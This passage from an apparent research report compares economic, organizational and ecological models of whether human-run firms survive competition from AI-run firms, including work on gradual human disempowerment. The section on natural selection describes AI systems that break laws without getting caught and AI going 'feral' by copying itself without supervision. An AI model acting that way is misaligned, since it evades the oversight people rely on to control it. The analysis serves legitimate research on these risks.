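The gap in dollars can never exceed the human-run firm's cost of $110. Once AI-run lessons cost $10, further savings can widen the gap by at most $10. At any t above about 37, the human-run firm keeps some customers even if its rival's lessons cost nothing to produce. The ratio of costs has no such limit, and each tenfold fall in the AI-run firm's cost leaves human-run firms with about a tenth of their previous share, until they can't cover their fixed costs.

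The Hotelling column also assumes that a single AI-run firm charges $83 for an hour that costs it $10, and that it doesn't copy the conversation course. If competition among AI-run firms forced the price down to $10, the human-run firm would need a t above 100.

The models also give different results for a human-run firm that cuts its costs by using AI as a tool. If both firms' costs fall by 90 percent, to $11 for the human-run firm and $10 for its competitor, the human-run share at t = 20 rises from 42 to 49 percent, while relative revenue at σ = 4 stays at 75 percent. If both costs instead fall by $90, to $20 and $10, the share at t = 20 stays at 42 percent, but relative revenue at σ = 4 drops to about 12 percent.

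The models give different results because Hotelling's learners each buy one hour, whereas learners in the Dixit–Stiglitz model spend a fixed budget. Hotelling's learners therefore weigh a saving in dollars against their taste for conversation. In the Dixit–Stiglitz model, a lower price also means more lessons for the same money. Learners in that model mix several courses, while Hotelling's each choose one, but this doesn't explain the different results. Anderson, De Palma and Thisse (1988) showed that Dixit–Stiglitz demand can also come from people who each choose a single product and spend a fixed budget on it.

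Whether the winner-take-all or the niche-sustaining model fits depends on the product. Human-run producers have better prospects against nearly free AI where people buy a fixed amount. For example, people buy one funeral or one tax return, and a very cheap alternative doesn't make them want ten. But someone with $30 a month for entertainment may well choose whatever provides the most of it. Language lessons could go either way, since some learners need forty hours to pass an exam and others study as much as they can afford.

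In Melitz and Ottaviano's *Market Size, Trade, and Productivity* (2008), a high-cost firm's survival depends on the number of competing products as well as their prices. Demand for a product falls to zero above a maximum price, so a firm whose unit cost exceeds that price closes even if it has no fixed costs. The maximum is a weighted average of the most anyone would pay if there were no alternatives and the average price of the products on sale. The average price gets more weight when there are more products.

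Suppose the most anyone would pay for an hour is $300, and this figure and the average price have equal weight in setting the maximum a firm can charge. If the average price falls to $10, the maximum is $155, and the human-run firm can still sell lessons that cost it $110. If there are also four times as many courses on sale, the maximum is $68 and the firm can't sell them. At an average price of $120, it would stay in business with either number of courses. Human-run firms might therefore survive if their rivals are very cheap or very numerous, but not if they are both.

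### What AI could change

All these calculations hold some things constant that AI might alter, beginning with t and σ themselves. Economists usually interpret them as tastes, but Matveenko (2017), in *Logit, CES, and Rational Inattention*, shows that ignorance can produce the same behavior. In this model buyers care only about getting the most for their money, but finding out prices takes effort. Some of them buy the dearer product by mistake, and the market as a whole behaves as if people valued variety. The elasticity of substitution is

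σ = 1/λ + 1

where λ is the buyer's cost of information. If λ falls from 1/3 to 1/49, σ rises from 4 to 50, and the human-run firm's relative revenue drops from 75 percent to 1 percent, although nobody's tastes have changed.

*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) suggests that AI agents buying on people's behalf could intensify competition, because they may search with less effort or know more about the products. They may also weaken the protection that sellers get from customers' habits. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants*, simulated a car-rental market in which language models played both renters and sellers. Renters without assistants read the terms on about 83 percent of days, but canceled an unwanted extra in time on only 36 percent of rentals. Assistants with permission to cancel raised that to 97 percent. Sellers responded by raising their daily rates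 and cutting fees, and renters with assistants kept roughly two-thirds of their savings.

All the simulated sellers had the same unit costs, so the experiment doesn't show whether a higher-cost seller would survive. The simulated renters also read far more fine print than real people do. Huang and Xiao cite theoretical work in which better-informed search weakens competition instead. For example, an assistant that understood a learner's tastes might find a course the learner liked too much to be tempted by a discount elsewhere. Such assistants could help human-run firms whose customers really prefer them, but would hurt firms that rely on customers not shopping around.

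The human-run firm's cost of $110 depends on wages. Melitz's model, in which labor is the only input and every firm pays the same wage, wouldn't describe a firm that ran mostly on computers. If wages made up $80 of the $110 and AI reduced them by a quarter, the human-run firm's cost would fall to $90, below its rival's original $100. But if the rival's cost were $10, the human-run firm couldn't match it even with unpaid staff, because its other costs would still be $30. And if AI made the economy richer while people remained scarce, wages could rise and widen the gap.

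Wages are also most buyers' main source of income. Dixit and Stiglitz leave out income distribution and assume that people who become richer spend proportionally more on everything. Richer buyers would help human-run firms cover their fixed costs, and might also accept a larger premium for the lessons they like, which would raise t. But in a σ = 4 market with equal numbers of human-run and AI-run varieties, spending on lessons would have to grow about 570-fold to make up for a fall in AI costs from $100 to $10. If AI left most people poorer instead, fewer of them could pay $110 for an hour of conversation, however much they preferred it.

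The Dixit–Stiglitz and Melitz models also give each variety its own producer, but Hotelling noted that one seller can occupy several points on the street. If AI made new varieties cheap to produce, one AI-run firm could offer courses at every point, and a learner who wanted conversation would no longer have to put up with drills to get the lower price. A human-run firm would be safer if its customers valued something an AI-run firm couldn't copy, such as human origin itself. Melitz points out that in this kind of model higher quality has the same effect as lower cost. If learners valued an hour of human-run lessons 10 percent more than an hour of AI-run ones, the human-run firm's extra $10 cost would not put it at a disadvantage.

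## What do formal models of AI-run firms assume about competition?

Economists and AI researchers have recently built formal models in which AI and people compete within and between organizations. Most assume a form of competition at the outset, and that assumption strongly affects whether humans keep a place.

*Organizing Intelligence*, which Alex Imas, Andrew Koh and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind published in October 2026, describes firms in the most detail. In its main example, teams of people keep working even when AI surpasses every person at every skill. The teams survive because their pay falls far enough. Customer preference doesn't protect them, because buyers in the model don't care who made the product.

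### Skill, coordination and two markets

The example has six coders who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, six writers who score the reverse, and two coordinators who score 1 at both. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average coding and writing scores, which stays low if either score is low. A coder working alone has a competence of 1.8, but a team with equal numbers of coders and writers has a competence of 5. Such a team can therefore beat AI that scores 4 at both tasks, even though the AI is more competent than any member alone.

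Coordination determines how well a firm works as it grows. A larger firm can divide its work more finely, but its members lose time and information in passing work to each other. If c is the members' average coordination score, output per worker is highest when the firm has

1.75/(1 − c) − 1

members. That is six for coders and writers, who score 0.75, and 174 for AI that scores 0.99. Above a score of 1 there is no best size, because output per copy keeps rising as the firm adds copies. Imas, Koh and Legg call such AI supercooperative. Current AI seems to fall well short of this. They cite experiments that imply that doubling a team of AI agents raises its total output by only about 40 to 60 percent, though this ignores the value of finishing sooner.

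Firms can sell in two markets. The "deep" market has practically unlimited demand. In the "niche" market, each extra unit lowers the price, which reaches zero at 200 units. "Niche" refers only to the market's small size. Its buyers have no special tastes, and AI firms can sell there on the same terms as other firms.

The paper's definition of equilibrium includes winner-take-all competition. Anyone can start a firm in either market, so every firm that stays breaks even. An outsider can also offer to replace the whole industry, and succeeds if no worker or consumer would be worse off. The resulting industry produces its output at the lowest possible cost, so a human team whose product costs slightly more than AI's disappears unless its members accept lower pay.

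### Four levels of AI

The paper compares four levels of AI. Running one AI copy costs 1, and a person who doesn't work for any firm gets 0.25, so no one accepts a lower wage.

| Level of AI | AI skill | AI coordination | Specialists (coders and writers) employed | Specialist wage | Coordinators employed | Coordinator wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 12 | 4.15 | 2 | 2.41 |
| Minimal AGI | 1.7 | 0.78 | 12 | 2.90 | 2 | 1.30 |
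| Supercompetent | 12 | 0.78 | 12 | 0.39 | 2 | 0.48 |
| Supercooperative | 1.7 | 1.60 | 12 | 0.41 | about 1 | 0.25 |
| Superintelligent | 12 | 1.05 | 12 | 0.27 | 0 | – |

Minimal AGI (artificial general intelligence) matches the average person working alone. Human teams still produce more per member than AI firms do, so everyone keeps a job. But any number of AI firms can enter, which lowers the price in the deep market from 0.3 to about 0.2 and wages with it.

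Supercompetent AI is far more skilled, but its firms still have only about seven copies because it coordinates no better than before. The specialists move to the niche market. The coordinators join AI firms in the deep market, where they help the copies work together and now earn more than the specialists.

Supercooperative AI is no more skilled than minimal AGI, but a firm made up of it always has lower costs per unit as it grows. As demand in the deep market grows without limit, one giant AI firm takes over almost all production there. In the niche market, an AI firm would run out of buyers long before it grew that large. Human-only firms survive in the niche alongside a firm that mixes people and AI, although half of the coordinators' work disappears.

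With superintelligent AI, a single giant firm again supplies the deep market. In the niche, two human-only teams of six make 88 percent of the product and AI makes the rest.

The two coordinators, whose work is closest to management, are the first to lose their jobs. The model doesn't specify who makes a firm's decisions, so it can't directly show whether human-run firms survive. A human-only firm is certainly human-run, but a firm that mixes people and AI could be run by either.

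### Why the specialists keep their jobs

A firm of fewer than four copies of a superintelligent AI could supply the whole niche at a cost of 3.66. The specialists make 88 percent of the product, so together they can earn at most 88 percent of that cost, which is 3.23, or 0.27 each. That is 94 percent less than they earned before AI and barely more than the 0.25 they would get without a job. By the paper's formulas, their pay would fall below 0.25 if the AI were another 10 percent more skilled. Imas, Koh and Legg don't consider employment beyond the threshold of superintelligence.

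The specialists may not be poor, depending on what they need to buy. Their wage falls from 4.15 before AI to 0.27 in the niche, but it still buys about 14 units of their own product because the price falls in proportion. However, the new wage rents only about a quarter of an AI copy, while the old one was enough to rent four. This outcome resembles relative disempowerment. The model doesn't include land or energy, but if they stayed as expensive as computing, the outcome would be closer to absolute disempowerment.

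### A higher outside wage

In the paper's second example, the outside wage, the amount a person gets without a job, is 1 instead of 0.25. AI skill stays at 4 while AI coordination improves from 0.80. At first, all twelve specialists work for a wage of 1.14. Their wage falls as coordination improves, reaching 1 when coordination is about 0.85. The specialists won't accept less, so AI-only firms become cheaper, every human-only firm closes, and specialist employment drops from twelve to zero.

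Human teams would have stayed in business if the outside wage had been 0.25. A human team makes 13.8 units per worker, so at that wage a unit would cost 0.018. AI with a skill of 4 can't produce a unit for less than 0.043 until its coordination exceeds 1.

Human employment falls abruptly because the goods are identical and the human teams all have the same costs, so every team becomes uncompetitive at the same time. Product differentiation could delay the loss or make it gradual. If all buyers would pay 10 percent more for human-made output, the human firms would last until AI coordination reached about 0.89. If some buyers would pay 5 percent more and others 50 percent more, employment would decline gradually. Teams whose customers would pay more than about 67 percent extra could survive until AI became supercooperative.

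People can also lose their jobs without any firm closing. In another of the paper's examples, also with an outside wage of 1, specialists and AI work in the same niche firm. As AI skill rises from 3 to 3.3, the firm cuts its specialists from 4.6 (the model allows fractions) to none. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, displacement is gradual when mixed teams of people and AI produce more than separate teams would. It is sudden when separate teams produce more.

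### Models in which no organization closes

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, by Subramanyam Sahoo, follows a single institution. It has no goods, rivals, entry or exit. In each year, the institution's human capacity to contest AI decisions is the previous year's capacity multiplied by

1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09 × U

where D is the share of decisions it delegates to AI, and U is 1 if the capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. As capacity shrinks, the institution delegates more. Sahoo reports that capacity falls too low to recover after 15 to 20 years. Formal channels for objections and rules that reserve attention for important problems delay this to between 25 and 35 years.

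The multiplier can't exceed 1, so capacity can never grow. The decline comes from leaving out growth, not from competition. Sahoo also reports that a larger package of reforms, including protected budgets and compulsory human deliberation, lets capacity recover, but the published equation can't produce a recovery. If training restored 4 percent of the lost capacity each year, capacity would settle at 19 percent of its original level even if the institution delegated every decision. That might still be too little to contest a decision, but the institution would have some capacity to rebuild from.

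As evidence, Sahoo cites a fall in US federal spending on prevention from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024. These figures don't measure delegation to AI, so they can't be used to test the equation.

Other models have many competitors, who switch strategies instead of going out of business. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) compares people who use no AI, people who use AI to complement their skills, and people who use AI as a substitute for their skills. Both groups of AI users do better than people without AI. But when everyone competes with everyone else, using AI as a substitute can spread through a population that uses it as a complement. The proposed safeguard is competition between groups, which could favor groups whose members keep their skills.

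In two other models, AI becomes less rewarding as more competitors use it. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026), people compare results and sometimes copy one another. A highly skilled person can do better without AI once enough others have adopted it.

*AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026) applies a similar idea to investment. AI systems tend to pick up the same signals about which assets to buy, whereas human analysts' signals are independent. Each new adopter therefore reduces AI's advantage, until the next institution would gain nothing by adopting it. Human analysts keep a niche because their AI-using rivals rely on similar signals, even though no client prefers a human. However, an institution that already uses AI falls behind if it stops upgrading.

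| Model | Are goods identical? | Do losers exit? | Is entry free? | What would change the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Organizing Intelligence* | Yes, within each market | Yes | Yes | If buyers' tastes varied, human-only firms would close one by one |
| Sahoo | No goods | No | No entry | If the institution could regain skills, capacity would settle above zero |
| *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* | No goods, only payoffs | Their strategy becomes rarer | A few adopters can introduce a strategy | If groups competed, complementary AI might last |
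| *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* | No goods, only payoffs | No, they switch | Fixed population | If AI stayed equally rewarding however many used it, fewer skilled people would hold out |
| *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* | Yes, everyone seeks the same returns | No, they switch | Any institution can adopt AI at a cost | If AI systems' signals were independent, human analysts would lose their niche |

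The switch to automation can also be sudden. In *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), firms choose between automating a service and keeping a team of people who work with AI. An automated firm rents computing only when customers arrive, but a firm with a team has to pay the team even when there are no customers. As more firms automate, people earn less in wages and spend less, so fewer firms can afford a team. A mostly human economy and a mostly automated one can then both be stable, and a modest improvement in AI can move the economy from the first state to the second while human teams are still technically viable. If the cost of keeping a team varies enough between firms, they automate at different times and the change is smoother.

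### Models that vary competition

Few models vary the form of competition. *The AI Layoff Trap* varies the cost of entry, and its firms all automate fully when entry is cheap but not when it is expensive. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) varies the number of AIs that bid for people's cooperation. People get a larger share when AIs compete for them, though copies of one model may bargain as a single party. But once AI no longer depends on people, the value of their cooperation falls to zero, however many AIs are bidding.

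*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates a labor market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. The arrival of AI raises unemployment by 4.1 percentage points when AI costs 70 percent of the human wage, and by 9.2 points when it costs as much as a person. The rise is smaller when AI is cheaper because firms can lower their prices, sell more and expand. Job losses therefore depend on how much more customers buy when prices fall. The model covers competition between workers, not between human-run and AI-run firms.

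*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) represents all production by a single firm. It describes competition between AI-native firms and human incumbents as "the most consequential remaining structural extension" of the model. *EconGym* (2025), an economic simulator that could be used for such work, lets researchers choose between perfect competition, monopoly, oligopoly (a few large firms) and monopolistic competition (many firms selling differentiated products). The firms in its oligopoly are all alike, so a researcher would have to add the cost gap between AI-native firms and human incumbents.

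None of these models appears to hold the cost gap between human-run and AI-run firms fixed and compare how the firms fare when goods are identical and when they are differentiated. That comparison would test the survival claim directly.

### Organized resistance

The models also leave out politics. Jedlička's critique of August 2026 objects that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes the danger worse, and it lists several social mechanisms they should include. People act on their interpretation of events, as when depositors who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. They organize, and their opponents organize in response. Early choices, such as the width of railway tracks, become hard to reverse. Countries with different institutions adopt the same technology at different speeds. People may also become attached to AI systems or rebel against them.

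Jedlička argues that such reactions could produce a "social singularity", in which the expectation of very advanced AI disrupts society enough to redirect AI development before that AI arrives.

The criticism that these models lack corrective feedback fully applies to Sahoo's equation, in which nothing can restore lost capacity. It applies less well to several others. In *Organizing Intelligence*, falling wages keep people employed, and in the investment model, AI's advantage shrinks as AI is used more. But these restoring forces are all economic, and none of the models includes strikes, voting or legislation.

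Adding politics to the economy of *Organizing Intelligence* wouldn't always help human-run firms. If protesters won unemployment benefits that raised the outside wage from 0.25 to 1, people without jobs would be better off, but human-only firms would now close once AI coordination reached 0.85. If the protesters also won a 25 percent tax on running AI copies, those firms would last until AI coordination reached at least 0.93, as long as untaxed firms abroad couldn't sell in the same market.

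Legal liability could have a similar effect. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts a drift toward a "Hollow Economy", with high measured activity and little human control, because firms keep the gains from automation while others bear the risk of rare disasters. Firms that had to pay for those disasters would have more reason to keep people checking AI's work.

Jedlička acknowledges that the paper doesn't turn its mechanisms into a systematic procedure for building scenarios. The paper therefore doesn't estimate how strong a backlash would have to be, or how early it would have to come. The mechanisms can also work in AI's favor. Jedlička expects that people whose incomes depend on AI companies could become a powerful bloc of "AI-loyalists" who defend the companies against the protesters.

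## What does ecology say about weaker competitors surviving?

Ecologists have concluded, much as economists have, that a competitor that is worse overall can still last if it depends on somewhat different resources from its rival. They have also worked out how different the two must be, and how to tell a secure competitor from one that is slowly disappearing. Writers on AI have used ideas from ecology and evolution both to predict that AI will displace people and to argue that many kinds of competitor will survive.

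### Competitive exclusion

In the early 1930s the Soviet biologist Georgy Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism that eats bacteria, in the same culture. According to *Competitive Exclusion Principle*, an online summary of the idea, both did well for four days, and then one died out in 17 days while the other thrived. This is competitive exclusion, in which one competitor eliminates another that depends on the same resources but uses them less well.

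Hardin (1960), in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, states the general rule that "complete competitors cannot coexist." If two populations live in the same place in the same way, and one multiplies even slightly faster, the other eventually disappears. Hardin imagines a bank that pays one depositor 2 percent interest and another 2.01 percent. Whenever their combined savings reach $2 million, the bank takes back half, in proportion to what each holds. The second depositor ends up with everything. The arithmetic is the same as in replicator dynamics. Because the rates are so close, if the two start with equal savings, the first depositor's share takes about 47,000 years to fall to 1 percent.

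Competition can be certain to eliminate one species even when it is uncertain which species will win. Hardin describes experiments in which Thomas Park and colleagues kept two species of flour beetle together in closed containers. One species always eliminated the other, but under some conditions the same species did not always win, however carefully the researchers controlled the environment.

The principle is hard to refute because when two similar species coexist, a biologist who believes in it assumes they differ in some unnoticed way and looks for the difference. Hardin accepted this, and argued that scientists can test such a principle only as part of a larger theory. *Competitive Exclusion* (1960), which appeared in the same journal four months later, called the principle a "trite maxim" that might lead people to neglect important evidence. Arguments about AI can be circular in the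 same way. If a human-run firm closes, that seems to confirm the principle, and if the firm survives, it must have had a niche. Making a real prediction requires measuring how unequal the competitors are and how much they depend on the same things.

### How much worse a competitor can be

Modern coexistence theory provides both measures. Chesson, in *Ecological Niches and Diversity Maintenance*, uses κ for a species' average fitness, meaning how well it is adapted overall to the place where it lives. Niche overlap, ρ, runs from 0 for species that share no resources to 1 for species that use them all in the same proportions. Two species coexist if

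ρ < κ₁/κ₂ < 1/ρ

At ρ = 0.5, a species survives as long as its rival is less than twice as fit. At ρ = 0.95, it survives only if its rival is less than about 5 percent fitter, and at ρ = 1 it dies out if its rival is fitter at all.

The formula works because a species that becomes common uses up the resources it relies on most. If its rival relies mainly on other resources, the common species limits its own growth before it can crowd the rival out. Song, Barabás and Saavedra (2019), in *On the Consequences of the Interdependence of Stabilizing and Equalizing Mechanisms*, give the overlap as

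ρ = √(a₁₂ × a₂₁ / (a₁₁ × a₂₂))

where a₁₂ is how much each member of species 2 slows the growth of species 1, a₁₁ is how much each member of species 1 slows the growth of its own kind, and so on. Overlap is high when outsiders do nearly as much harm as members of one's own species.

The same condition applies to a simple version of the language-lesson market. Suppose the keenest learner would pay $150 for an hour of either kind of lesson if no other lessons were on sale. Each extra hour of one kind lowers that kind's price by a fixed amount and the other kind's price by ρ times that amount. Firms selling either kind expand as long as they make a profit.

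Chesson measures a species' fitness as what it can take in when resources are plentiful, minus what it needs to maintain itself, adjusted for how sensitive it is to shortages. The equivalent for a firm is $150 minus its unit cost. This difference is $40 for human-run firms and $50 for AI-run ones, so human-run firms are 80 percent as fit and survive if the overlap is below 0.80. The table shows how this limit changes with the AI-run firms' cost and with what the keenest learner would pay.

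| AI-run unit cost | Highest survivable overlap if the keenest learner would pay $150 | Highest survivable overlap if the keenest learner would pay $120 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| $50 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| $10 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| $0 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

The same 10 percent cost gap is a modest handicap when people value lessons at well above their cost, but a twofold handicap when they value them at barely more than cost. As in Hotelling's model, human-run firms can survive even if AI-run lessons cost nothing to produce, but only if the two kinds of lesson are very different.

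A weaker species can also survive because a predator feeds mainly on the stronger one. A tax of $5 an hour on AI-run lessons would have a similar effect. In the first row, it would raise the limit from 0.80 to 0.89 when the keenest learner would pay $150.

Fitness and overlap are separate terms in the formula, but Song and colleagues show that a change in one nearly always changes the other, sometimes enough to reverse the expected benefit. This could easily happen to a human-run firm that adopts AI tools. Suppose its overlap with AI-run firms is 0.75, just low enough to survive in the $150 market. The tools cut its cost from $110 to $103, which raises the overlap limit to 0.94. But they also make its lessons more like everyone else's, which raises its overlap to 0.95, so the firm can no longer survive.

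### Whether a rare type can grow

In frequency-dependent selection, a type's advantage depends on how common it is. In the replicator dynamics of the lesson firms, human-run firms faced the same cost gap at 50 percent of the market as at 1 percent, so nothing stopped their decline. If rarity helped them, their decline would slow and eventually stop.

Ecologists therefore ask whether a species can increase when it is rare and its rival is common. Chesson treats this ability as the mark of stable coexistence. Populations can fluctuate, as long as each species recovers after falling to a low level. Equally fit species whose niches overlap completely would fail this test. Their numbers drift at random until one after another dies out, though new arrivals may replace them.

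Suppose every human-run lesson firm has closed, and AI-run firms have expanded until an hour of their lessons sells for $100. Someone now opens a human-run firm. If the overlap is 0.5, its first hour sells for $125, which is $15 more than it costs, so the firm can grow. If the overlap is 0.9, the hour sells for $105, which is $5 less than it costs, so the firm loses money from the start.

A count of surviving human-run firms is weaker evidence than this test, because old firms may be living on savings and habit, as the slower depositor does for thousands of years. If new human-run firms can grow without subsidy in an industry that AI-run firms already dominate, they have a niche.

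Rarity hurts newcomers in Adler's markets for stars, but it helps AI investors in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*.

### From species to organizations

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman applied these ideas to organizations in "The Population Ecology of Organizations" (1977). They argued that organizations find it hard to change because managers have already spent money on equipment and training, departments defend their budgets, and laws and customers' expectations tie firms to their existing practices. An industry therefore changes largely because some kinds of organization fail and new kinds open. If Hannan and Freeman are right, many human-run firms would close before they could hand their decisions to AI, even if their owners were willing.

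Glenn Carroll's resource partitioning theory (1985) explains why small specialists can do well in a market that a few giants dominate. Large generalists compete for the middle of the market, where there are enough buyers to spread the cost of a big operation. Some fail, and the survivors grow and move toward the middle, leaving buyers with unusual tastes to smaller firms.

In a simple example, a city's newspaper readers are lined up by taste from 0 to 100. One big newspaper appeals to readers from 10 to 60 and another to readers from 40 to 90, so specialist papers have the outer 20 percent to themselves. If one big paper fails, the other moves to the center and appeals to readers from 20 to 80. It has more readers than before, but the specialists now have 40 percent of the range to themselves. Carroll studied failures among local newspapers in the United States and found that specialist papers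 were less likely to fail where the market was more concentrated. Other researchers have since used the theory to explain the revival of craft brewing.

If the theory applies to AI, human-run specialists would do better beside one giant AI-run firm than beside several medium-sized ones, which matches the result of adding AI-run firms to Hotelling's market. But the giant needs a reason to stay in the middle. Carroll's newspapers had one because they would have lost readers in the middle by trying to please those at both ends. An AI-run firm would not have this reason if it could offer each reader a different paper at no extra cost.

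### Does natural selection favor AI?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, makes the best-known evolutionary argument that AI could displace humans. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. He argues that AI systems meet all three, since companies build different systems, base new ones on old ones and copy those that succeed. AI systems could also evolve far faster than any animal, because a new version might take minutes to produce instead of decades.

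Hendrycks expects competition to favor AI systems that spread at people's expense, whether or not the systems intend to. An AI system told not to *get caught* breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will sometimes outperform it. Hendrycks also expects competition to remove people from firms, and compares a business that keeps human labor to a clothing company that insists on manual looms.

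The three conditions are enough for selection to occur, but they don't imply that the loser will disappear, since every pair of coexisting species also meets them. Hendrycks says the strength of the pressure depends on how quickly AI systems adapt, how varied they are and how fiercely firms and countries compete. But the argument for complete displacement depends on AI becoming better than people at essentially everything. This repeats the performance claim, and survival also depends on overlap, which is low when buyers don't treat human-run and AI-run products as interchangeable.

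In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich object to a different step. They argue that Lewontin's conditions don't specify who does the selecting. Natural selection in the wild tends to produce selfish animals, but people have bred many dogs to be obedient, and breeders kill or sterilize those that bite. On this view, AI systems are domesticated because people decide which ones to copy and release. They add that competition between firms can make a technology safer. Air travel became much safer in a competitive industry because passengers and regulators punished airlines that had accidents.

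Hendrycks anticipates part of this reply, arguing that under strong competition people choose whatever keeps them competitive, so it makes little difference that people are the ones choosing. Both sides make the outcome depend on what buyers and regulators reward. Competition encourages airline safety because passengers can see a crash and avoid the airline. It would protect human oversight in the same way only if customers or regulators could tell which firms lacked it and penalized them.

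Domestication also does little to protect human-run firms. It concerns the character of AI systems, and a firm's owners would hand pricing and hiring to an obedient system more readily than to a treacherous one. Even if Boudry and Friederich are entirely right about selfishness, people could still lose their role in every important decision.

Friederich and Boudry do concede that AI would be dangerous if it went "feral", copying itself without human supervision and competing for computing power and money. In *The Selfish Machine*, a summary for general readers, Boudry (2025) reports that writing the paper shifted both their views. Friederich now worries less about evolution, though still about other routes to disaster, while Boudry takes the evolutionary danger more seriously. In the paper, they also argue that AI systems that redesign themselves would be choosing their own traits with foresight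 instead of undergoing blind selection. That might prevent the traits Hendrycks fears, but people would no longer be the ones choosing which traits AI systems have.

### Competition and diversity

In a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge questioned whether harsh competition produces a single winner. Plankton compete fiercely in water that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced the rest. Millidge gives several reasons. Extra ability brings diminishing returns, and an organism that uses energy on one ability has less for others. Each new species also creates openings for more, such as parasites and predators. Once a species becomes very common, others gain by specializing against it.

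Plankton are harder to explain, because many species coexist while competing for the same scarce nutrients, and competitive exclusion predicts that only one should be left. Hutchinson (1961) presented this puzzle in *The Paradox of the Plankton*. The principle follows mathematically from its assumptions, so at least one of them must be false for plankton. One possibility is that conditions keep changing before any species can exclude the others. Plankton show that many competitors can last in a seemingly uniform environment, but they don't show that a particular one will.

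Millidge also argues that competition can produce values much like human values. Groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't, so evolution favored friendship and anger at cheats. Competing AI systems might develop something similar if there are many of them, none is far stronger than all the others together, they can gain from trade, and they remember who cheated.

### Where firms and AI systems differ from species

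Firms can copy their rivals' methods, whereas a beetle can't copy another beetle's better digestion. Boudry and Friederich point out that this copying makes technological evolution much less like natural selection. As with the lesson firms, copying can narrow a cost gap, erase what made a human-run firm distinctive, or turn that firm into an AI-run one while it stays in business.

AI systems can also occupy many niches at once. Limited energy forces an animal to specialize, but it constrains a company less, because the company can train one version of its system for grammar drills and another for role-playing games. Suppose human-run conversation lessons overlap by 0.5 with each of these, and the two AI-run products don't compete with each other. In the $150 market, if only one of the AI-run products were on sale, a human-run firm could sell its first hour for $125, which is above its cost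 of $110. With both on sale, that hour sells for only $100, and the firm can't cover its cost. Song and colleagues warn that the two-species rule doesn't extend simply to larger communities, where even the ability to grow when rare doesn't guarantee survival.

Finally, a market or society could be full of different AI systems and have no place for people. Hendrycks accepts that diverse groups often decide better than a single expert, but doubts that this will protect humans once AI is better at all kinds of thinking. Hendrycks notes that adding toddlers to a jury of adults doesn't make it more accurate. Several commenters on the transcript of Millidge's talk similarly objected that AI systems might form alliances and trust one another without including humans. Millidge doesn't assume that people would be included automatically, and suggests connecting human brains directly to computers so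 that people could communicate fast enough to take part.

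## How winner-take-all are real markets?

Economists judge how hard it is for weaker firms to survive in real markets in two main ways. They compare the efficiency of surviving firms in the same industry, and they measure market concentration, the share of sales that the largest few firms in a market hold. Surviving firms differ greatly in efficiency, which suggests that weaker firms can often survive. But large firms' share of national sales has also been rising for decades, and some economists expect AI to speed this up.

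### How far apart surviving firms are

If every small disadvantage put a firm out of business, the firms left in an industry would be about equally efficient. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson 2010), a review of the research, reports that American factories are far from that. It compares plants by total factor productivity, which is how much a plant produces from a given amount of labor, equipment and materials. In the average manufacturing industry, the plant at the 90th percentile makes 1.92 times as much from the same inputs as the plant at the 10th. In China and India the ratio is over 5. By comparison, a human-run lesson firm whose costs were 10 percent above its rival's would have only a small disadvantage.

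Some of the spread comes from imperfect data. In Collard-Wexler (2011), *Productivity Dispersion and Plant Selection in the Ready-Mix Concrete Industry*, concrete plants at the 90th percentile of productivity appear four times as productive as those at the 10th under a simple statistical method, but twice as productive under a more careful one.

Much of the spread is also temporary. A plant typically keeps only 60 to 80 percent of its lead or lag from one year to the next, so a plant that is 20 percent below average today would be about 2 to 7 percent below it in five years. Collard-Wexler argues that inefficient concrete producers close slowly because of this volatility and the high cost of building a plant. An owner who has already paid for the plant can reasonably wait out a bad year, but if a human-run firm's handicap were permanent, its owner would have no better year to wait for. So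 the spread among factories probably overstates how large a lasting gap a firm can survive.

*The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences* (Syverson 2012) reports that more productive firms are more likely to survive in virtually every country, period and industry that researchers have studied. But demand for a firm's product seems to matter more. Syverson describes work with Lucia Foster and John Haltiwanger on products that are nearly identical whoever makes them, such as sugar, white bread and cardboard boxes. They could count physical output, which let them separate a plant's efficiency from the demand for its product. A shift in demand affected a plant's chance of survival four times as much as an equal shift in efficiency.

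The same researchers found that new plants were more efficient than established ones but sold only a fraction as much, because winning customers took years of deliberate investment. As in Adler's markets for stars, this delay protects whichever firm is already established, whether humans or AIs run it.

### Does easier switching remove weak firms?

Ready-mixed concrete starts to harden in the truck, so builders buy it from nearby plants, and each area is a separate market for almost the same product. Syverson (2004), in *Market Structure and Productivity*, used these markets to test whether weak firms disappear where buyers can switch easily. In areas with a lot of construction, plants are close together and builders have more choice. The least productive plants there were more productive than the least productive plants elsewhere, average productivity was higher, and productivity varied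 less between plants. Syverson found a similar pattern across 443 manufacturing industries, where producers of more interchangeable products differed less in productivity.

Hotelling's model predicts this pattern when distance matters less to buyers. But the pattern could also arise if competition pushed every plant to work better without closing any more of them.

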